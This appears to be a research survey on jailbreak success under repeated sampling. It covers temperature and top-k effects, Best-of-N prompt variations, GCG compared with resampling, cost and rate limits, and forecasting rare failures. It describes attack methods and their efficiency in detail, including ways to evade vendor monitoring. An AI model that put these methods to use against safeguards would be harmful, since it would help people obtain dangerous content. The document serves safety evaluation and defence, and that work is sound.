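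The rates are so high partly because the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, told the models to explain financial crimes frankly and without moral judgement. Temperature can't have much effect on refusals that the system prompt has already removed, so the results might differ for models that refuse nearly everything.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and its hosted GPT-4o. The models answered about 90 safety prompts between 20 and 100 times each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The average failure rate stayed roughly the same across temperatures for three of the models, but for GPT-OSS-20B it fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

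A higher temperature probably didn't make GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and at temperature 0, 6.1% of the model's answers were gibberish, while only 1.7% were harmful answers or other failures to refuse. The drop in the total failure rate is larger than that 1.7%, so most of it must come from less gibberish. That would fit the tendency of greedy decoding to get stuck in loops. A tester who looked only at the total could easily conclude that sampling makes this model safer.

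These tests stop at a temperature of 1, so they don't show whether the effect stays small at a temperature of 2, where Howard and colleagues found that even recent models sometimes stopped refusing.

### Searching for a harmful answer

Larsen and Broadwater could only count answers that happened to come up. Lin and colleagues asked whether a harmful answer exists at all among those a model could plausibly give, which they call the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a prompt $x$, a set of sampling settings and a judge $J$, the task is to find an answer $r$ of $n$ tokens such that

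$$P(r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon \, L_n \quad \text{and} \quad J(x, r) = 1$$

Here $P$ is the probability of that exact answer under the chosen settings, and $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens of an answer the model samples. Lin and colleagues estimated $L_n$ from answers to harmless prompts. The number $\varepsilon$ sets how unlikely the harmful answer may be relative to $L_n$, and they normally used 0.0001.

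The threshold has to depend on the answer's length because each extra token makes that exact answer less probable. A fixed threshold that suited a ten-token answer would rule out almost any 200-token answer.

Their program first samples ten ordinary answers. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible answers, in which each branch is a token that the settings allow, prioritizing branches that a judge model scores as promising. It stops when it finds a harmful answer above the threshold, runs out of branches or has run for ten minutes.

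The table shows the share of 128 harmful prompts for which the program found such an answer at each model's default settings. The middle column shows the share for ordinary repeated sampling that processed the same number of tokens.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
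| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |

The search doubled the figure for Llama 3.1 8B but added only two or three percentage points for the three largest models. For most models, ordinary sampling had already found most of the harmful answers.

The gap between one greedy answer and a search can be much wider when an attack has already rewritten the prompts. On one such set, Qwen 3 gave harmful answers to 13.3% of the prompts with greedy decoding, while the search found harmful answers for 46.9%. Many attacks that appear to fail under greedy decoding have evidently moved the model close to complying.

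### Why top-k leaves more harmful answers within reach

Changing the cut-off can make the search succeed far more often. Llama 3.1 8B has a default temperature of 0.6 and a default top-p of 0.9. When Lin and colleagues used top-k instead, the success rate rose from 24.2% to over 90%, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20.

If a refusal token has a probability of 99.9%, a top-p of 0.9 leaves the search only that token, while a top-k of 10 leaves it nine others, one of which may begin a harmful answer. The same happens at every later position. At the default settings, the search chose from about 2.3 tokens per step on average, whereas top-k provides exactly $k$ before the likelihood threshold removes any.

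Top-k makes these harmful answers only slightly more likely, and all of them are possible without a cut-off. Top-p removes many of them wherever the model strongly prefers to refuse. In this example, someone sampling with a top-k of 10 would still get the refusal token 999 times in 1,000.

The result therefore supports using top-p more than it supports avoiding top-k. All eight models use top-p by default, some together with top-k, so a user would have to turn top-p off to reproduce the conditions behind the 90% figure, which anyone can do on an open-weight model. Further training can also help. A version trained with a defence called latent adversarial training kept the rate at 2.3% under a top-k of 5.

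### What a found answer means

Lin and colleagues say an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 corresponds to a jailbreak that may appear once in 10,000 answers. Their definition doesn't support this, because $\varepsilon$ is relative to the probability of one exact text, and even a typical exact text is very improbable. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 70,000. An answer 10,000 times less likely would appear about once in 700 million draws.

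The true risk could be much higher than that, since the same dangerous content can be worded in many ways and the search stops after finding one. But the discovery rate doesn't measure that risk. Measuring how often users will get a harmful answer requires sampling ordinary answers and counting the harmful ones.

At the stricter threshold of $\varepsilon = 1$, a harmful answer counts only if it is at least as probable as an average answer of the same length. The search found such answers for 12.5% of the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 11.7% that ordinary sampling found. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.00000001 raised the rate to 31.3%, but many of the additional answers would almost never appear in normal use.

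The judge is another source of doubt, as it was in Larsen's study. In an efficiency test, the full version of the program examined about 9,700 complete or partial answers per prompt. A search that stops at the first apparent success gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake, and one false alarm is enough to count the prompt as a failure.

Failed searches are even harder to interpret. At the default settings on Llama 3.1 8B, the program found a harmful answer for 31 of the 128 prompts, ran out of time on 89 and finished without finding one for only 8. For Llama 3.1 70B, it found one for 17, ran out of time on 53 and finished without finding one for the remaining 58, partly because the larger model's refusals left fewer alternatives to explore. A timeout doesn't show whether a model is safe or unsafe on a prompt, so the 8B model can't be called safe on all 97 prompts where the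 search found nothing.

This affects the evidence Lin and colleagues give for the hypothesis that safety training fits a model's default settings. For 30 prompts, they found no harmful answer at Llama 3.1 8B's default settings but did find one under the alternatives they tried. However, if only 8 searches at the defaults finished without success, the default searches for at least 22 of these prompts timed out.

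Most of the alternatives also allowed more tokens, which makes a harmful answer more likely to exist regardless of the model's training. One alternative, a top-p of 0.8, allows fewer tokens than the default at the same temperature, so it can't add a harmful answer that the default rules out. It can only make the tree smaller, so that the search gets further in ten minutes, or raise the probability of an existing answer above the threshold. Drawing several thousand ordinary answers to those 30 prompts at each setting would be a much better test of whether the defaults are special.

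## What happens when the same request is sent many times?

A model that refuses a harmful request 99 times out of 100 will pass most ordinary tests, but someone who sends that request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

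$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each try independently has a small probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after about $0.7/p$ tries and 95% after about $3/p$. These thresholds are about 70 and 300 tries when the chance per try is 1%, and about 700,000 and 3 million when it is one in a million.

The formula applies to a single request and can greatly overestimate the success rate if $p$ is an average over a test set. Suppose a model always answers one request in ten and always refuses the other nine. The success rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after 50. If the model instead had a 10% chance of answering each request on each try, 99.5% of the requests would succeed within 50 tries. Two models with the same single-try score can therefore have very different success rates when an attacker repeats requests.

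Judging errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 100. In the 100-answer test by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when they sent each of the 50 requests once. After 100 tries, a check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 40 and the judge model counted 25. An informal reading by hand found about 21. Repeating the requests clearly did produce harmful answers, but the phrase check more than doubled the apparent effect.

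Research on repeated sampling covers two practices that are easy to confuse. Plain resampling uses the same prompt for every try, so $p$ stays fixed and only the random choice of tokens differs. The other practice makes small random changes to the prompt before each try, so each try has its own $p$.

### Resampling an unchanged prompt

Resending the same request takes no skill, and it can be enough to get a harmful answer from a small open model. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent 100 requests from the HarmBench test set to Llama 3.1 8B without any jailbreak text. A judge model rated at least one of 50 answers harmful for 46% of the requests, and at least one of 1,000 answers harmful for 65%.

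A separate breakdown by temperature covers four open models and gives slightly different numbers. These are the success rates at a temperature of 1:

| Model | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from a harmful start | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

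The last two models have had extra safety training. (Circuit breakers are a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content.)

Success rates on Llama 3.1 8B vary widely between requests. If every request had the same 12% chance on each try, nearly all 100 would succeed within 50 tries, but 29 had not succeeded after 1,000. Many of those 29 probably have a success rate below one in a thousand. Some of the other requests must succeed far more often than 12% of the time. Repeating a request mostly helps when the model usually refuses it but sometimes answers.

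Temperature matters more as the number of tries grows. For a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 16% with greedy decoding and 12% at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, a difference that could easily be chance. After 100 answers, it was 44% at 0.7 and 56% at 1, and after 1,000 answers, it was 61% at 0.7 and 71% at 1. Above 1, it fell sharply because the text became incoherent. So the most dangerous temperature when someone can ask 1,000 times was around 1, a common default.

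Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat at a much higher temperature, 2, and 83% of the prompts succeeded. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that any new jailbreak that gets many tries should have to beat plain resampling.

There are reasons to discount the 83% somewhat. Many of the 160 prompts, such as requests for tips on using adult dating apps, aren't clearly harmful, and the earlier study had already found a 31% success rate on a single try. Judges are also less reliable at such a high temperature.

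Beyer and colleagues used no top-p or top-k cut-off, which probably raised their figures too. When Lin and colleagues sampled from the same Llama model at its default settings, which include a top-p of 0.9, they found harmful answers to only 11.7% of their prompts. The two tests used different prompts, judges and numbers of answers, so top-p can't explain the whole gap.

The judge is also a weak point here. Two people checked 400 answers that it had flagged in tests of several attacks. They agreed with it on 59% of the flagged greedy answers, and on 54% of the flagged answers that were the only one in their batch. If a batch has three flagged answers and each has a 54% chance of being a real success, there is a 90% chance that at least one is real, so correcting for these errors lowers the 50-answer results only slightly. But this assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, and it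 may well make the same mistake every time on the same request. The paper's corrected single-answer rates also imply that people agreed with about 79% of the flags, not the stated 59%.

### Sampling more or searching for a better prompt

Many published attacks use nearly all their computation to find a better prompt, then test it with one greedily decoded answer. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), for example, adds a string of tokens to the request and improves the string step by step, using the model's gradients to estimate how each change would affect the answer.

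Beyer and colleagues calculated that one step of the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens each. Across five attacks, the computation for one step was equivalent to sampling between 35 and 392 answers. A GCG run of 250 steps therefore takes about as much computation as sampling 23,000 answers.

Attackers can get the same results with up to 100 times less computation than the standard procedure by stopping the search for a better prompt early and sampling 100 to 200 answers. At equal computation, more sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. One reason is that searching longer often does little to improve the prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, consistently produced better prompts as they went on. Even GCG mainly reduced refusals and did little to make the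 other answers more harmful.

These savings apply to people who run the model themselves. GCG needs the model's gradients, so nobody can run it directly against a hosted model. API customers also pay by the token, regardless of what the computation costs the vendor.

The number of answers sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. With GCG prompts and one answer per request, Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 25% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 32%. With 50 answers, Gemma was worse, at 73% against 65%. These gaps are small for a test of 100 requests, but a variant of GCG gave a clearer result. The models tied at 37% with one answer, but with 50, Gemma reached 84% and Llama 68%. Under plain resampling, Llama was less safe throughout. A ranking based on single answers can therefore fail for requests that an attacker has optimized, even if it holds for ordinary ones.

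Beyer and colleagues also optimized the prompt to make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, without aiming for any particular answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, this produced harmful answers to 84% of requests within 50 tries, compared with 46% for plain resampling. This method adds randomness only at the start, whereas a high temperature adds it at every token and soon ruins the text. Its success fits the shallow alignment explanation.

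### Random variations of the prompt

Best-of-N is the best-known attack that varies the prompt. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested it on the leading hosted models of the time in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They scrambled letters inside words, capitalized letters at random and changed an occasional character, while keeping the request readable. For each of 159 HarmBench requests, they sent up to 10,000 variations at a temperature of 1, took one answer to each variation and stopped when a classifier flagged a success. They then reviewed the flagged answers by hand.

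| Model | 100 variations | 1,000 variations | 10,000 variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single unmodified request succeeded 0.6% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant harmful information, even if incomplete, though they describe most successes as comprehensive. The success rates rose smoothly enough that the researchers could forecast later results from the first 1,000 variations.

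The attack also worked when the request was text in an image or a spoken recording, with random changes to features such as the font or the speed of the voice. Requests that took many tries on one model tended to take many on the others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The difficulty of jailbreaking a request therefore depends partly on the request itself.

### Where the randomness comes from

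Best-of-N gets its randomness from changes to the prompt and from sampling the answer. Hughes and colleagues separated the two sources by removing one at a time.

First they removed the variations and sent each original request 500 times at a temperature of 1. Success rates with variations were 3.5 times as high as without them for two of the models and 22 times as high for the third. The paper's text appears to swap the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Going by its cost table, 500 variations succeeded on about 57% of requests to Claude, compared with roughly 2.5% for plain resampling. The figures were about 66% and 19% for GPT-4o, and about 23% and 7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

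The researchers next kept the variations but lowered the temperature to 0. The attack success rate fell by only 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and by a small amount for most models, but by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repeating an unvaried request at temperature 0 achieved almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Most of the useful randomness in Best-of-N comes from varying the prompt. A small change to the prompt alters the logits from the first token of the answer, so even greedy decoding can produce a different answer. A vendor that fixed the temperature at 0 would stop most plain resampling but do little to stop Best-of-N.

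Successful prompts often failed when Hughes and colleagues sent them again, so sampling still affects whether a prompt works. Over 100 repeats at temperature 1, the average success rate ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

These rates are low for a reliable jailbreak but high compared with the success rate of an average variation. About half of the requests to GPT-4o needed more than 100 variations, so a typical variation of those requests worked less than 1% of the time. A successful prompt worked 24% of the time when resent. The two rates would be about the same if all variations of a request were equally good, so some variations must be much better than others, and the attack is partly a search for them.

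Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studied both kinds of repetition together. If an attacker tries $N$ variations of a request and samples $M$ answers to each, and $p_a$ is the chance that one answer to variation $a$ is harmful, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - \left(\mathbb{E}_a\left[(1-p_a)^M\right]\right)^N$$

where $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over variations. If every variation has the same $p$, only the total number of answers matters, and the expression reduces to the simple formula with $k = NM$.

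Suppose instead that one variation in ten has a 20% chance of success per answer and the other nine have none. An attacker with 100 tries succeeds 87% of the time by using 100 variations once each, 61% of the time by using 10 variations 10 times each, and only 10% of the time by sending one variation 100 times. Resending the original wording is like the last case, and extra tries help little if that wording has almost no chance of success.

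Biroli fitted a model of this kind to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the variations were made by adding random noise to the prompt's numerical representation rather than by changing its letters. At first, sampling more answers per variation was as useful as adding more variations, but the returns then diminished. The fitted values put this point at around 2 answers per variation for Llama 3.1 8B and around 15 for Gemma 2 9B. A simple probe of the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, explained 69% of the differences in success rate between variations of a request. This is good evidence that the prompt sets the probability of success and sampling then determines whether a particular attempt succeeds.

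The absolute rates in that study are much less reliable. In a blind check of 500 answers, a person found only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The person also found 3% of the answers that both judges had passed to be harmful, with a margin of error from 1% to 9%. Both judges passed nearly all answers, so they may have missed more harmful answers than they caught.

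A judge that samples its own verdicts adds more randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested Best-of-N and three other attacks on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so the judge's sampling had caused it. Some of their tests used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict would move the result by ten percentage points.

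### Models from 2025 and 2026

Evidence on newer hosted models comes mostly from attacks that add jailbreak text, and the results vary widely between attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares success rates on one try and within a query limit. For an adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 12% to 44%. For three other attacks on the same model, it rose only from 1–3% to 2–5%. Extra tries seem to help most when the prompt already brings the model close to complying.

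The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests more recent models, but for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as prompts that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Both random search and expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok and Gemini, expert-guided search found about ten times as many as random search.

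This is encouraging for Claude and GPT, since attacking a model with this kind of random search takes few resources. But a model could have no universal jailbreak and still answer a particular request once in 500 tries.

Few published rates exist for plain resampling on the largest recent models. Biroli left these models out because of the computing cost and because the vendors' terms of service prohibit such tests. Independent researchers therefore know most about repeated sampling on small open models, where an attacker has the least to gain.

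### Cost and rate limits

Price did little to prevent repeated requests in 2024. Hughes and colleagues estimated that 100 variations of each of the 159 requests would cost about $9 with GPT-4o, including the classifier that checked the answers. With 10,000 variations of each, the cost was $866 for GPT-4o, $1,352 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3,428 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the cheapest models, the classifier accounted for 95% of the cost.

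The $9 figure is probably too low. The published costs rise in exact proportion to the number of variations, but the attack drops each request once it succeeds, so early rounds cover more requests and should cost more than later ones. Even several times that amount would be trivial, though, and an attacker normally wants an answer to one request rather than 159.

Returns diminish with more attempts. On GPT-4o, the first $87 brought the success rate to 74%, and the next $779 added 14 percentage points. Combining Best-of-N with another jailbreak is a cheaper way to succeed on the harder requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding a long series of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests cut the number of variations needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to fewer than 300, although each prompt was much longer.

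Rate limits mainly add time. At a hypothetical limit of 50 requests a minute, 10,000 tries take 3 hours and 20 minutes. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding per try would reach an even chance of success in under two minutes, while one with a one-in-a-million chance would take almost ten days. A rate limit is therefore useful only if the model already refuses very reliably. It must also count answers or tokens, because some APIs return many answers per request. OpenAI's chat API allows up to 128, which raises a 1% chance per answer to 72% per request.

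A large number of tries may be more useful to the vendor as a warning sign. *LaCache* (2026) applies the same formula to attacks on systems that store and reuse model answers, and finds that an attacker would need on the order of a hundred attempts for an even chance of success. That many attempts would make the attacker much easier to detect with ordinary monitoring of request rates and duplicates. Plain resampling should be especially easy to notice, since every prompt is identical. Random variations avoid exact duplicates, so the vendor would have to recognize thousands of slightly different prompts as the same request. An attacker could still spread those prompts over many accounts.

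Rate limits and vendor monitoring don't apply to people running open-weight models. They can also sample many answers to one prompt with relatively little compute, because the software needs to process the prompt only once. They still have to find the harmful answer among the refusals. This is easy for a threatening letter, but someone who needs correct technical instructions may not be able to tell a working answer from a plausible wrong one, and sampling more answers doesn't solve that problem.

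## Can a small test predict how often a model will fail at scale?

Before releasing a model, a developer may be able to test each request only 100 times, while the public may send billions of messages after release. The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ is not enough to predict failures at that scale, because $p$ can differ greatly between requests.

### Why the average rises slowly

Suppose half of the requests in a test set have a 1% chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The average is 0.505%. The table compares this set with one in which every request has a 0.505% chance.

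| Tries per request | Half at 1%, half at 0.01% | All at 0.505% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 55% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 82% | over 99.9% |

In the mixed set, nearly all of the easier requests have succeeded after a few hundred tries. After that, more tries add new successes only in the harder half, where one try in 10,000 works.

After 10 tries, the two sets of requests look almost the same. A tester who recorded only the overall success rate couldn't tell whether 1,000 tries would succeed on half of the requests or nearly all of them. Telling the sets apart takes more tries and a separate count for each request.

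### Where a power law comes from

With many levels of difficulty instead of two, the average can keep rising slowly over a huge range of tries. In the Best-of-N experiments, the share of requests for which no try had yet succeeded fell roughly as a power law for most models, meaning that each tenfold increase in tries reduced it by about the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling, because for any single request the chance that every try fails should fall exponentially, which is much faster. They reanalyzed the data on 159 harmful requests and confirmed that it does fall exponentially for each request, and that the power law appears only in the average.

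Let $f(p)$ describe how the chance per try is distributed across requests. The share still holding out after $k$ tries is

$$S(k) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \approx \int_0^1 e^{-kp} f(p)\,dp$$

A request whose chance is well above $1/k$ has almost certainly succeeded by then, so for large $k$ only the values of $f$ near zero matter. If $f(p)$ is close to $C p^{b-1}$ there, for some positive constants $C$ and $b$, the integral becomes

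$$S(k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is just another constant. This is a power law with exponent $b$.

The condition is that the share of requests with a chance of success below $p$ has to shrink in proportion to $p^b$ as $p$ approaches zero. With $b = 0.3$, for example, about half as many requests have a chance below one in 10,000 as below one in 1,000, and the number halves again below one in 100,000. Making ten times as many tries then halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law in the average implies this pattern among the hardest requests.

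The two-group example doesn't meet the condition, because none of its requests has less than a 0.01% chance of succeeding per try. Its success rate reaches 99.998% at 100,000 tries. Llama 3 8B, the one model in the Best-of-N data whose success rate rose faster than any power law, was similar. Every request to it succeeded within the budget, so it had no long tail of very hard requests.

A test set may also contain requests that never succeed, and the curve then levels off below 100%. A test of 10,000 tries cannot distinguish these requests from ones that succeed once in ten million tries, but a forecast for a billion tries depends heavily on the difference.

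Researchers have often forecast a model's success rate over many tries by plotting success against the number of tries on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this goes wrong. The points on the plot aren't independent, because they all come from the same answers, and some are much noisier than others. The straight line also assumes a power law, which may hold only for more tries than the test included. On real data, the lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

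Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the count of successes on each request. They also divided their tries unevenly, always giving the next one to a request with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest requests determine the result at scale. They checked their forecasts against 10,000 recorded tries on each of 100 to 200 harmful requests, maths problems or programming tasks. With an average of 1 to 100 tries per request, their forecasts of success at up to 1,000 tries were more accurate than those of the older methods. But they couldn't measure chances below about one in 10,000, and they point out that large developers need forecasts for far more tries.

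### Does the exponent stay the same?

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Near zero a Beta distribution is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, which is exactly the condition above. A power law with the fixed exponent $\alpha$ is therefore built into the assumption, although it holds only once the number of tries is fairly large. If $\text{ASR@}n$ is the success rate measured after $n$ tries, the forecast for $N$ tries is

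$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They used 100 tries on each of 159 HarmBench requests to predict the success rate after 1,000. The tests covered two models, two judges and three attacks: random changes to the text, a model that writes suffixes (ADV-LLM) and a reasoning model that rewrites requests (Jailbreak-R1). For comparison they also used a naive forecast, which applies the single-request formula to each request's measured rate. That method treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. These are the results with one of the judges:

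| Attack | Model | Naive forecast | Beta forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1 mini | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Random text changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

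Across all 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive forecast. The largest error was 6 points. Cutting the test set to 80 requests made little difference, so a tester doesn't need a large benchmark to predict the effect of a tenfold increase in tries.

In September 2026 Biroli challenged the fixed exponent. In Biroli's model, the chance that an answer to one variation of a request is harmful is

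$$p = e^{-s - h/T}$$

capped at 1, where $T$ is the temperature. The number $s$ is the request's baseline safety, and $h$ is an extra barrier that differs at random from one variation to the next. Five parameters describe a whole model: the average and spread of $s$ across requests, the average and spread of how susceptible requests are to variation, and the correlation between baseline safety and susceptibility.

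This makes the logarithm of a request's average chance follow roughly a bell curve, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. The remaining requests therefore disappear faster and faster, and the exponent grows with the number of tries. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at 2 variations to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Making ten times as many tries breaks about a fifth of the remaining requests when the exponent is 0.1, and 99% of them when it is 2.

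Biroli fitted the statistical model to results from up to 100 variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests, then predicted the results for 10,000 variations. For two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the predicted share of requests for which every variation had failed was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. A Beta fit on the same data was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 variations. Beyond that, every variation had failed for less than one request in 1,000, which is a fraction of a request in a set of 400.

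The fit behind the better forecast used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times as many as the run it predicted. Feng and colleagues needed 100 answers. Biroli's test is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't yet offer a way to forecast the curve from a small number of answers.

Feng and colleagues' results slightly support Biroli. Their forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, which is what a growing exponent would produce. The evidence is weak, since most of the misses are small and each pairing of attack and model appears twice, once for each judge. If Biroli is right, though, a power-law forecast understates the risk, because it predicts that the model will resist more requests than it really does.

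The size of the test set can also change the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported in 2026 that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Biroli argues that this would happen with any finite test set, because at some point only the hardest request has not yet succeeded, and the curve then depends on that request alone. When Biroli took smaller random subsets of the requests, the change came earlier, as this explanation predicts.

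Because the formula includes temperature, results at one temperature can be used to predict results at others. For example, a variation with $s = 2$ and $h = 4$ has about a 0.25% chance of success at temperature 1 and a 1.8% chance at temperature 2. Its chance can't exceed 13.5% at any temperature, because temperature doesn't affect $s$. In a test on 100 requests, the formula's error was between a seventh and a quarter of that of a version in which temperature scales the whole barrier. But the formula has no term for incoherent text, so it can't reproduce the sharp drop above temperature 1 that Beyer and colleagues found.

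### Rare failures among many different requests

Feng and Biroli both repeat a fixed list of requests more and more times, so their forecasts depend on the requests that take the most tries to produce a failure. A company that releases a model, by contrast, will receive an enormous number of different requests, many of them only once, and the first serious failure will probably come from a request that is unusually likely to cause one.

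Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst request would be. They call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Even when every sampled answer in a test is a refusal, these probabilities differ, and the largest ones contain information about what a bigger sample would bring. The method converts each probability $p$ into a score,

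$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends the line to rarer requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Along the line, it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

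For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can get from the log-probabilities without sampling.

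The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

The fixed sentence is a poor measure of real harm, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by about 17 percentage points on average, but were right 75% of the time about whether any request would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

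The forecast is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but too rough for a precise estimate of risk. It depends entirely on ten requests, so a different random sample can change it considerably. The largest extrapolation was also less than a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would be a millionfold.

### Judges, test prompts and attackers who learn

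Judging errors can distort a forecast more than the choice of curve does. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one refusal in 1,000 as a success. In the two-group example, this barely affects the easier requests, but it raises the apparent success rate of the harder ones from 0.01% to 0.11% per try, so nearly all of their measured successes are mistakes. Because the harder requests determine what happens at scale, the measured overall success rate after 1,000 tries rises from 55% to 83%.

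In Biroli's data, one judge flagged 4.4% of the smaller Qwen model's answers as unsafe, while a stricter judge flagged 0.3% of the same answers. With the first judge, all 400 requests had produced an answer flagged as unsafe within about 100 variations. With the stricter judge, some had still not done so after 10,000, and the fitted model predicted that about 20,000 would be needed. Biroli's forecasts were about equally accurate for both judges. A forecast predicts what the judge will flag, so it can match later measurements very well and still be wrong about harm.

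Reading the flagged answers by hand removes false alarms and is feasible when successes are rare, but it doesn't recover harmful answers that the judge missed. Finding those requires also reading a sample of the apparent refusals, which must be very large if misses are as rare as the failures themselves.

The prediction also depends on the choice of test prompts. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted numbers can change with the data set or the attack. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. They suggest drawing test requests from past usage or a small trial release. This should help for ordinary users, but it is much less help against people who start using the model for something new.

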